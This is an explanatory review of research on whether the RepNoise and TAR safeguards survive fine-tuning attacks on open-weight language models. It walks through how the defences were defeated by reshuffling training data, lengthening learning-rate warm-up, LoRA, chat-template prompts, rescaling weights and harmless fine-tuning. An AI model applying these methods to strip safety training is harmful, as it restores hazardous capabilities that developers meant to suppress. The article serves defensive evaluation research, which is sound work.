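# Qi et al. on evaluating tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight language models

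## RepNoise and TAR, and what their authors claimed

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-tests RepNoise and TAR, two defences designed to keep a language model safe even after someone retrains it. Small changes to the original tests, such as repeating the same attack with the training examples in a different order, often made both defences fail. The paper concludes that such defences are very hard to evaluate, and that a flawed test can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

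The preprint dates from December 2024, and ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the paper in 2025. Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei of Princeton University were joint first authors. Their co-authors were Tinghao Xie, Luxi He, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson, also of Princeton; Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Milad Nasr of Google; and Yangsibo Huang, who was affiliated with both.

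### Why public weights are hard to protect

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. To protect against misuse, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and put filters, monitoring and access controls around it.

Once the weights are public, people who run the model on their own machines can leave out the outer layer, the filter. Refusal training is part of the released weights, but anyone who has them can train them further. In a fine-tuning attack, someone continues the model's training on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Each step makes the model slightly more likely to comply instead of refusing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that a few harmful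 examples can be enough to degrade the safety training. This is probably because the model never lost the ability to comply. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that safety mechanisms occupy a small share of the weights and that safety training bypasses harmful capabilities without removing them.

Models with their safeguards removed are common. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 on Hugging Face in July 2026, using tags such as "uncensored" to identify them. Some developers now run this kind of attack on their own models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes fine-tuning the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how bad the worst case would be.

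An open-weight developer would want a safeguard inside the weights that survives further training. Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with significantly more difficulty. RepNoise and TAR both aim for durability, but only against fine-tuning attacks, not against other ways of editing weights, such as pruning (deleting selected parts of the network).

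### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues start from a threat model, meaning the defender's assumptions about the attacker's resources, methods and goals. Their attacker has the model's weights and fine-tunes it on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The defender can do nothing after release. The attack succeeds when the model's score on some measure of harm passes a threshold the defender chose, and the defence holds if reaching that threshold takes more training than the attacker's budget allows.

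The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of 333,963 question-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe, with the unsafe ones sorted into 14 kinds of harm. RepNoise needs both a harmful answer and a refusal for each harmful question, so its authors used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model, to write the refusals.

The defence itself is one more round of training before release. As a model processes text, each layer turns it into lists of numbers, the representations, from which later layers work out the next word. RepNoise trains the model to minimise a loss with three parts:

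L = L(harmless) + α · L(noise) − β · L(harmful)

L(harmless) is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's normal abilities. L(harmful) is the same error on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises it and the model gets worse at producing those answers. L(noise) measures how far the representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise, using the divergence KL(p(Z|X) ‖ N(0, I)), where X is the harmful text and Z its representation. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count.

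The noise term is the new idea. If the representation of a harmful text looks like random noise whatever the text was, it carries no information about that text, and neither does anything the model computes from it. An attacker would then have to teach the harmful behaviour more or less afresh. In practice the authors swap the KL divergence for a distance they can estimate from samples, apply it at every layer, and mask out the words that the harmful answer and the refusal have in common. (Anyone retraining the defence should check the code for α and β. The paper's equation puts α on the noise term, while its pseudocode, like the formula in Qi and colleagues, puts β there.)

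To test RepNoise, its authors attacked the defended model with 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples at three learning rates, which set the size of each training update. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with a classifier trained on BeaverTails. Before any attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.05.

| Learning rate and number of attack examples | No defence | Without the noise term | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
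| 3×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 6×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 6×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 8×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 8×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The RepNoise paper claimed a harmfulness score of 0.08 to 0.13 after attack, against 0.47 to 0.74 for the undefended model. The middle column suggests that the noise term accounts for most of this reduction, since raising the loss on harmful answers without it barely helps against the stronger attacks. General ability seemed to decline only slightly, with the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, falling from 0.46 to 0.45.

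The authors say these numbers are best-case in one respect, because they trained the defence on the same examples that the attacker then used. When they trained it on 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 others, the scores hardly changed (0.08 to 0.12), so the overlap seems harmless. However, both sets came from BeaverTails.

### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on unlearning instead, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Its method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), is designed to make unlearning hard to undo. The paper also tries TAR on refusals, with a much smaller gain, and Qi and colleagues left that version out of their evaluation.

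The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) estimates how much a model knows that would help someone build a weapon. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to hazardous information instead of asking for that information directly, on the theory that a model without the related knowledge will also lack the hazardous information. Guessing scores 25%. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters) scored 70.5% on the biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio.

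TAR uses a forget set of text whose content the model should lose and a retain set of text whose content it should keep. For biosecurity, another language model sorted biology passages from a large public text collection by whether they dealt with cellular biology. This gave 7,558 passages to forget and 42,426 to retain. A second biology dataset added more text to the forget set.

The first stage, Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise. It assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the forget set its own fixed random vector and trains the model to turn its representation of the token toward that vector. At the same time, the model trains normally on the retain set. On its own, this stage lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 27.3%, but it offered little resistance to fine-tuning attacks, which raised accuracy to 59.4% on average.

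Resistance is the job of the second stage, which borrows from meta-learning, the practice of training a model with an eye to how it will respond to later training. Meta-learning normally looks for weights from which new tasks are quick to learn. TAR looks for weights from which the attacker's task is slow. Each round goes like this:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, run a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps. Call the resulting weights attack(θ).
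2. On forget-set text that the simulated attack did not train on, measure how far the attacked model has recovered.
3. Measure how well the unattacked model θ still handles the retain set.
4. Adjust θ to improve both measurements, throw the attacked copy away and start again.

The authors ran 750 of these outer steps. As a formula, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · E[ L(tamper)(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L(retain)(θ)

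where E is the average over the simulated attacks, and λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1 set the balance. L(retain) combines the usual prediction error on the retain set with a penalty for letting the internal representations drift from those of the starting model.

For step 4, calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the outcome of the attack would require differentiating through all 64 training steps, which is hardly feasible with 8 billion parameters. TAR therefore uses a first-order approximation. It writes attack(θ) as θ plus a shift and treats the shift as independent of θ. It can then compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones.

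The authors first tried the obvious choice for L(tamper), which was to drive up the attacker's own loss. That loss rose sharply in the first few steps but was soon low again, so the defence only delayed the attack. They then switched to entropy, rewarding the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the next token after the attack. With that version, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulated run. In one longer test, it never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. Complete uncertainty over the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.8.

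Qi and colleagues record the main claim of this first version, from August 2024, as resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, under red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the defence) with 28 test-time adversaries. The adversaries were mostly variations on one fine-tuning attack with different settings. In biosecurity, two of the 28 ran for 5,000 steps and the rest for 1,000. The attacks raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 24.0% to an average of 31.3%, while the best rival method in the main comparison ended at 57.2%. TAR reduced general ability more than RepNoise did, with accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects dropping from 67.3% to 54.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues later revised their claims, and their paper also appeared at ICLR 2025.

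### What the authors had already conceded

The appendix to the RepNoise paper shows that the method is not a general defence. Rosati and colleagues report there that an attack with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, about four times the highest rate in their main results, brought harmfulness back to 0.74. Training on the 10,000 examples twice also defeated the defence at learning rates of 8×10⁻⁵ and above.

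The choice of attack data mattered even more. When they attacked with 100 questions from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests quite similar to BeaverTails, harmfulness again reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for 100 BeaverTails examples. After fine-tuning on toxic text at the lowest learning rate, the defended model scored worse than the undefended one, 0.63 against 0.40. This dependence on the attack data seems the most damaging of the admissions, since a real attacker has no reason to use the defender's data.

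They also disclosed that results varied widely with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. With seed 17, the defence withstood three passes over the data at a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵, but with seed 7 it failed after one. The main results all used seed 42, and they said they left out averages over seeds because of this sensitivity.

Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that RepNoise performed poorly. In their refusal tests, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the RepNoise model 74.5% of the time after fine-tuning attacks, about the same as the 72.5% for a Llama-3-8B-Instruct with only ordinary refusal training. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it gives no sign that the defence worked.

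TAR was weak against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Two of the 28 adversaries used LoRA, and the paper states that TAR is "currently not robust" to them. This is a serious weakness because an attacker with limited computing power would probably try LoRA first. Yet the abstract states that "adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

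The authors had some grounds for expecting an easy fix. An earlier version of TAR had failed against an attack that mixed retain-set and forget-set training. After they added a similar attack to those simulated in training, WMDP-Bio accuracy after that attack dropped from 63.9% to 24.7%. A less favorable reading is that TAR works best against attacks resembling those it trained on. The paper acknowledges that attackers can eventually get around tamper-resistance and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released.

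Qi and colleagues picked these two defences partly because of this openness, since both papers clearly define a threat model and state the conditions under which the defence fails. The re-test was also cooperative. Qi and colleagues checked their re-implementations with the RepNoise and TAR teams, and they thank Domenic Rosati of the RepNoise team and Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and Mantas Mazeika of the TAR team for discussions and feedback. Rosati and colleagues had thanked Wei and Qi in the RepNoise paper.

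For RepNoise, Qi et al. tested the checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) that its authors had published, a derivative of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For TAR, they tested the biosecurity version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the second checkpoint by default, as its authors had asked, and sometimes the first. All the results given here for the two defences come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

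## Repeating the fine-tuning attack with other seeds, code and settings

Someone judging a durability claim can start by rerunning the defenders' own attack. Qi and colleagues did this for both defences, then varied the order of the training examples, the training code and the training settings. They mostly used attacks that the defenders had claimed their methods could withstand, so a harsher threat model can't easily explain the defences' failures.

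### Other random seeds

Fine-tuning processes the examples in small batches, and each batch changes the weights that the next one starts from, so the same examples in a different order produce a slightly different model. The difference usually hardly matters, but if a defence is only barely strong enough, the order can determine whether the attack works.

The released RepNoise code kept the examples in a fixed order and always picked the most probable next word when the model answered test questions. According to Qi and colleagues, this left no randomness in the attack. They turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times with different seeds, keeping the checkpoint, data, settings and harmfulness classifier the same.

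Qi et al. reproduced the published RepNoise scores when they did not shuffle the fine-tuning data. When they did shuffle it, the published scores fell within the range of their five runs, so the original numbers were genuine. However, at the two highest of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had scored 0.72 to 0.74 for harmfulness in the original tests.

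TAR had the same problem. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks re-tested by Qi et al. failed completely and that the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. These figures also fell within the range of the new runs, but the most successful of five runs for each attack raised accuracy from about 25% to over 60%. The undefended model scores about 70%.

The TAR code enabled shuffling, but a library function could replace the random order with a fixed one or override the user's seed with a default, so that changing the seed had no effect. Qi and colleagues got around this by shuffling the dataset beforehand. Anyone repeating such a test should check that runs with different seeds use the examples in different orders.

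An invented example shows why repeats matter so much. Suppose an attack breaks a defence in 20% of runs. A defender who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold. Over five independent runs, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or about 67%. The attacker can keep trying until a run works, which takes five runs on average, and throw the failures away.

By the same arithmetic, five runs in which the safeguard held would be weak evidence that it is robust. This attack would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and it would take 14 runs to push that chance below 5%. Five runs were enough for Qi and colleagues because one successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but five are too few to tell how often each attack succeeds.

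Repeating the attack also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues put the larger RepNoise attack at about 9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations and the full-size TAR attacks at about 9 × 10¹⁷. The latter would take a single Nvidia H100 chip roughly 40 minutes at 40% of its peak speed. These estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but even if they are several times too low, a serious attacker could still run the attack dozens of times.

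### A standard trainer and corrected data

Both defence teams had written their own training programs for the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. The attacks on RepNoise became stronger and more consistent, and the defended model ended up about as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more consistent and generally more successful.

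The main text attributes the RepNoise difference to the trainer alone, but according to the appendix, the new runs also computed the training loss differently and sampled the model's answers instead of always taking the most probable word. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the trainer's effect. Since the undefended model went through the same procedure, the comparison still shows that RepNoise gave no visible protection in the new setup.

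While rebuilding the test, Qi and colleagues found three faults in RepNoise's evaluation. One involved padding, the filler tokens added to shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The loss should ignore padding, but RepNoise's attack code counted it, along with the words of the question. Part of each update therefore trained the model to predict filler and question text instead of harmful answers. This probably weakened the attack, though Qi and colleagues didn't measure the effect separately.

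A more obvious problem was that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data used to train the defence and run the attack. It is hard to say whether this helped the defence or the attack, because both involved training on those items.

The labels were the other weak point. BeaverTails often contains the same question several times, with different answers and conflicting safety labels, so identifying harmful examples requires something like a majority vote. RepNoise used each label as given, which may have let unsuitable examples into the training, attack and test data.

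To see whether the overlap mattered, Qi and colleagues assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 test questions, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defence's training data. They drew both sets from BeaverTails because the RepNoise paper had claimed protection only against data similar to the defence's training data. The RepNoise model still did no better than the undefended one, whether the attack used 1,000 examples or all 4,986.

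The new attack data may have been slightly more potent than the old, because where a question appeared more than once, Qi and colleagues kept the answer that the classifier rated most harmful. Still, the undefended model was fine-tuned on the same data, and a useful defence should have left some gap between the defended and undefended models.

### A longer warm-up, and LoRA

One of the original attacks on TAR used a 30-step warm-up, in which the learning rate rose from a very small value to its full value, and then kept the rate constant. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve. They used the same training data, number of training steps and amount of compute.

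| Attack on TAR, 1,000 steps | Operations | Outcome in the first TAR paper | Outcome for Qi and colleagues, using TAR's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, half-size batches | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | No recovery | Above 60% in the most successful run |
| No warm-up | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | About 45% | Above 60% in the most successful run |
| 30-step warm-up | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | No recovery | Above 60% in the most successful run |
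| 100-step warm-up, then decay | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | Not tested | Consistently recovers most of the accuracy |
| LoRA, no warm-up | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | Largely breaks the defence | Largely breaks the defence |

This is worse for TAR than the seed results, because an attacker using the original settings might need several attempts, while the new schedule worked reliably with no extra compute.

Qi and colleagues found the new schedule by looking at how TAR resists. In the attacks that it withstood, the loss shot up during the first few steps. The gradients, which tell the trainer how to change each weight to reduce the loss, were enormous at that point. In its simplest form, a training step is

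new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate. A huge gradient can therefore throw the weights far off course and wreck the model before it relearns anything. During a warm-up of W steps, the learning rate at step t is only t/W of its full value. At step 10, a 30-step warm-up has reached a third of the full rate and a 100-step warm-up only a tenth. With the longer warm-up, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

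In the main text, Qi et al. only suspect this explanation, but in the appendix they call the exploding gradients the key reason that TAR hinders attacks. The simple formula also omits that AdamW, the optimiser in these attacks, rescales gradients before applying them, so a gradient a thousand times larger doesn't mean an update a thousand times larger. Still, the explanation led to the correct prediction that gentler first steps would defeat the defence.

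Tamirisa and colleagues note that whenever TAR kept accuracy low on the forbidden subject after an attack, accuracy on the permitted subjects was also low. This too is what one would expect if the attack had broken the model as a whole. They consider this acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's problem. But they warn that honest users' fine-tuned models may also perform poorly if their data happens to contain material from the forget set.

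Attackers can see when training has broken the model and made it useless to them, and they can try again with other settings. A longer warm-up is one of the first things anyone would try when training is unstable.

TAR's training may explain the gap. The revised paper lists six simulated attacks for the biosecurity version. All six started at the full learning rate, with no warm-up, and changed all the weights, so the training included no LoRA attacks.

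The LoRA attack in the table differed from the second attack only in using LoRA, and it needed about 20% less computation. Qi and colleagues confirmed that TAR is vulnerable to LoRA fine-tuning, which the TAR paper had already acknowledged, and argued that this counts as a security failure if an attacker might use LoRA.

### The TAR authors' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in an appendix to their revised paper, where they confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. They traced the original error to the same data-loading fault. The library had overridden their seeds, so their tests used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training.

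After fixing the fault, Tamirisa et al. repeated a 1,000-step attack with the training data in five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in all five runs, then varied between them. They report similar consistency at 500 steps for nearly all of their other attacks. Their abstract now claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, while the first version claimed thousands.

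They also reran the main evaluation with 26 attacks of 500 steps each and three seeds per attack. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 28.1% before the attacks to an average of 35.2% afterwards. They still consider this substantial progress, since TAR trained against simulated attacks of only 64 steps and held up against attacks nearly eight times as long. Increasing the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps made the resistance last longer, so a defender with more computing power might be able to extend it further.

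The reply deals well with the shuffling problem. It identifies the cause, reports a corrected experiment and narrows the claim to match. But three seeds are still few. In the invented example above, three runs would reveal the attack only about half the time.

The revised paper does not settle the problem with the warm-up. Three of the 26 attacks on the biosecurity model have a 30-step warm-up, and two others repeatedly lower and reset the learning rate. None of the 26 combines a 100-step warm-up with cosine decay, the schedule that had broken TAR most reliably. Qi and colleagues ran that attack for 1,000 steps, so their result doesn't strictly contradict a claim about 500 steps. But the loss fell smoothly, which gives little reason to expect a 500-step plateau, and the revised paper contains no test that would show one.

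Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness also varies against LoRA-type attacks and against some learning rates unlike those used in its training. Adding such attacks to the training simulations may fix a particular weakness, but a developer has to choose which attacks to simulate before releasing the model, and attackers can then choose different settings.

The 500-step limit is rather arbitrary. The revised threat model gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable budget and excludes attackers who would spend a significant fraction of what it cost to pre-train the model, but the gap between the two is enormous. By the rough estimate above, 500 steps take about 20 minutes on one chip, and an attacker who can run 500 steps can presumably run 1,000.

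### What RepNoise's authors found later

In February 2026, four of RepNoise's authors and several new colleagues published *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They write that existing defences "fail under systematic evaluation", citing both Qi and colleagues and their own new tests, and they don't defend RepNoise's original result.

Qi et al. also changed the tests by shuffling the data differently for each of three seeds, trying five learning rates and using a warm-up for the first tenth of training. Their main test covered biosecurity versions of RepNoise and TAR that other groups had built on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The attack fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, with another 255 held back for testing, and stopped once accuracy passed 60%.

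At the lowest learning rate, the attack did not pass 60% against either defence in the full 510 steps, ending at 47% against RepNoise and 31% against TAR. At the four higher rates, it passed 60% after an average of 30 to 40 steps against RepNoise and 66 to 126 against TAR. A model with ordinary unlearning and no protection against tampering lasted 20 to 33 steps. TAR therefore slowed the attack by a factor of roughly three or four, while RepNoise added very little delay.

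At most of these rates, TAR withstood far fewer than "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, but the tests aren't equivalent. Training on questions from the benchmark itself is a more direct attack than training on biology texts, the method used in the TAR paper. A version of TAR built by another group may also be weaker than the original.

In a separate test with BeaverTails, RepNoise kept harmful answers to about 10% at the lowest learning rate, but at the next lowest rate the share passed 60% after about 216 steps. Rosati and colleagues describe the training and test data as non-overlapping, but they used BeaverTails' standard 30,000-example training set and its companion test set, where Qi and colleagues had found the 75.3% overlap. Their paper on RepNoise doesn't mention removing duplicates, so this result needs some caution.

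The 2026 paper also gives a different explanation of why such defences work. It reports that the defended models' weight matrices had much the same overall scale as the original model's, and infers that the defences instead make the loss almost flat in the directions the attacker needs, so ordinary training makes little progress.

To test this, Qi et al. rescaled some of the weights so that the loss became steeper but the model's outputs stayed the same. RepNoise had previously stayed at 46% for 510 steps, but after the rescaling it passed 60% in 26 steps. TAR had previously reached 30% after 510 steps, and after the rescaling it averaged 51% after about 70, although at least one of those runs damaged the model.

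Flat directions and exploding gradients may describe different stages of an attack, though they sound like opposites. Rosati and colleagues also saw unusually large gradients at the start. RepNoise and two other methods, but not TAR, later settled into a region of very small gradients. On both accounts, the resistance depends on how the attacker trains, which the defender can't control.

The paper proposes its own defence, SpecDef, which slows fine-tuning far more. It also proves that an attacker who understands the method can restore the original training speed by adding layers to the model, with an overhead that grows in proportion to the model's size.

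## Testing whether the knowledge is gone and what else the defence changed

RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove knowledge from a model, so that an attacker would have to teach it again. If they only hide the knowledge, the attacker only has to uncover it. Qi and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by changing the format of the test questions and by fine-tuning the defended models on data that should not have helped recover it.

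### The same questions in another format

The standard WMDP-Bio test gives the model a question and its four options as plain text, then counts whichever of A, B, C and D is the most probable next token as the answer. TAR's first checkpoint scored 24.0% this way, about the same as guessing.

However, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a chat model, and people normally use it with a chat template, a fixed format that marks where each message begins and ends. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in this template, the first checkpoint mostly replied in sentences, so its first token no longer reliably showed its answer. They had GPT-4o and human labellers identify the chosen option in the replies, and counted a reply as wrong if it contained none. Accuracy was above 45% whether GPT-4o or the human labellers read the replies.

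An even smaller change had a similar effect. Llama 3's chat format opens with a special start-of-text token, which the standard test leaves out. Adding only this token raised accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%. With 1,273 questions, a guesser would score within about 2.4 points of 25% nineteen times out of twenty, so luck can't explain either result. Learning can't explain them either, because these tests leave the weights unchanged. The undefended model scores over 70% in the plain format, so the new prompts seem to have restored only part of the lost accuracy.

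Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their training data. Part of the retain set came from Magpie, a collection of instructions and answers, and this part contained a lot of forget-set content. TAR had therefore been training the model both to forget and to retain some of the same biology. Because the Magpie data was in the form of instructions and answers, the model may have retained its biology knowledge mainly for prompts that looked like a conversation, although neither team tested this.

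The TAR team cleaned the data, retrained with the same settings and released a second checkpoint, which no longer has the weakness. Qi and colleagues measured scores between 24.3% and 28.1% for every combination of chat template and start token, and reading the full replies didn't raise the score.

Most people would use the model with a chat template, so using one is hardly an attack. The first result is therefore in scope, even though TAR's threat model excludes attacks through the prompt.

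The second checkpoint may still have weaknesses of this kind, because nobody can try every prompt. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from the key words in a question, and that emphasising those words in the prompt can bring back supposedly forgotten answers without further training or access to the weights. Prompts like these may be worth trying on the second checkpoint.

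### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues propose that if a model has lost its knowledge of X, fine-tuning it on data that contains nothing about X should not bring that knowledge back. This criterion can refute a claim of unlearning but can't prove one, since a model that doesn't recover the knowledge after fine-tuning on one such dataset might recover it after fine-tuning on another.

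Qi et al. fine-tuned a model defended with RepNoise on each of two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set taught the model to play an "absolutely obedient agent" that begins its answers by agreeing. The other contained examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, that the model represents internally much like harmful ones. After 25 passes over either set, the model had largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions.

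This is strong evidence that the knowledge was not removed. A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model how to answer many different kinds of harmful questions, so the answers must have drawn on what was already in the weights. In the obedient-agent test, the questions also came with an instruction to obey, which may account for some of the effect. The Alpaca test used a neutral prompt.

Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests and concluded that RepNoise defends against both kinds of data. Their numbers are less reassuring. They had GPT-4 rate the models' answers from 1 (harmless) to 5:

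| Fine-tuning data | Undefended model, before and after | RepNoise, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 obedient-agent examples | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 |
| 52,002 Alpaca examples | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 |

RepNoise helped somewhat in the first test, but in the second the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one. The authors also fine-tuned on five harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data. This hardly made the RepNoise model more harmful, but it didn't make the undefended model more harmful either, so the results are little evidence about the defence. After fine-tuning on one of these tasks, an attack with 1,000 BeaverTails examples raised harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training first. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that harmless fine-tuning might undo the defence.

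RepNoise's developers had also tried to measure how much information it removes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that sees only the model's internal representations, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. If the information is gone, the probe should do worse, and it clearly did for an early version of RepNoise. For a later version, which resisted attacks better, the probe's accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Judging by its name, the checkpoint that Qi and colleagues tested is the later kind. Recognising harmful answers is different from being able to produce them, but the developers had used the probe as evidence of removal, and that evidence is mostly absent for the later version.

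Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's second checkpoint on biology passages from the retain set, using the 100-step warm-up that had worked earlier. After 1,000 steps, the model had largely recovered its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, both with TAR's own code and with the Hugging Face trainer.

### Hidden or relearned?

The TAR result is harder to interpret because the retain set also consists of biology text. The language model that sorted the passages may have put some in the wrong set, and general biology could plausibly help with WMDP-Bio's questions. The attack used 1,000 batches of 64 passages, about one and a half passes over the retain set, which is enough text for a model to learn from.

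Inference is a third possibility, between hidden knowledge and relearning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that a model can often infer an unlearned fact from related facts it still has. Retain-set training might supply or strengthen those related facts. An attacker wouldn't care how the model arrived at the answer, but such a model would fail Qi and colleagues' criterion even if the fact itself were gone.

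One reason to doubt that relearning explains everything is that TAR's own training used the same retain passages, and accuracy stayed low. This is only weak evidence, because the rest of the training was pushing accuracy down at the same time.

The second and stronger reason is that, under some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on the biology passages also restored the model's accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. Biology texts are unlikely to teach a model cybersecurity, so TAR had apparently suppressed those answers as a side effect, and further training undid the suppression. Some of the recovery in biology probably happened the same way.

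But further training doesn't always undo TAR. To show that honest users can still adapt a TAR model, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity version on economics texts. Accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while WMDP-Bio accuracy barely changed, from 28.1% to 30.1%.

But their learning rate was 2×10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the retain-set attack. Fine-tuning on economics texts may have failed to restore the biology knowledge because the texts contained no biology, or because the updates were too small to undo the defence. Fine-tuning on economics at the higher rate, with the longer warm-up, would help distinguish these explanations, but neither team reports doing this.

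The ideal control would be a model that had never seen the forget-set material. If fine-tuning that model on the retain set left its WMDP-Bio accuracy low, relearning could not account for TAR's recovery. Qi and colleagues didn't run this control, which would require expensive training from scratch on filtered data. Without it, one can conclude that TAR hides at least some of the knowledge it suppresses, but not how much.

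### Evidence from other unlearning methods

Studies of other methods have come closer to ruling out relearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two methods on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. RMU, published with the WMDP benchmark, pushes representations of hazardous text towards random noise, much like RepNoise and the first stage of TAR. NPO trains the model to avoid unwanted answers.

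Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29.9% to 61.6% for RMU and from 29.5% to 52.7% for NPO, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Ten examples can't contain much of the knowledge the benchmark tests. Łucki and colleagues also restored RMU's accuracy completely without any training, by cancelling certain patterns in the model's internal activations as it ran. They conclude that such methods mostly hide knowledge, as refusal training does. Three of their paper's six authors (Wei, Huang and Henderson) also worked on the re-test of RepNoise and TAR, so the two studies are not fully independent.

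NPO held up better than RMU, which Qi et al. take as a sign that it removes knowledge more deeply. It also lowered MMLU more, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Removal may therefore be a matter of degree, and removing more knowledge may reduce general ability more.

The cleanest evidence comes from facts that a model could not have learned anywhere else. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of these authors, then tried to bring back their names with two kinds of harmless data. The first was other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions.

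The similarly worded questions contained none of the missing names, yet they consistently brought back more of them than the questions about the same authors did. With one unlearning method, a few updates on the similarly worded questions were enough to recover names, while even many updates on the questions about the same authors recovered none. The names were invented, so the model can't have guessed or deduced them, and they must still have been in the weights.

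This contradicts *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark paper that found harmless data recovers more unlearned knowledge the more it overlaps with the unlearned material. Yoon and colleagues object that the BLUR datasets differed in size, so some gave the model more updates than others. When they gave every dataset the same number of training steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related data disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler recovered about as much as text about the books.

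The dispute affects how to interpret the TAR result. The retain set may have worked because it is about biology, or because its passages are written like those in the forget set. The economics texts probably differed in both respects, which is another reason that test is weak evidence. It would be sensible to test unlearning claims with harmless data that resembles the forget set in form, as well as data that resembles it in subject.

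### What else TAR changed

The second checkpoint gives stable, near-chance scores on WMDP-Bio, but other tests show that it is badly damaged. Qi and colleagues compared it with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Original model | TAR, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions (% correct) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
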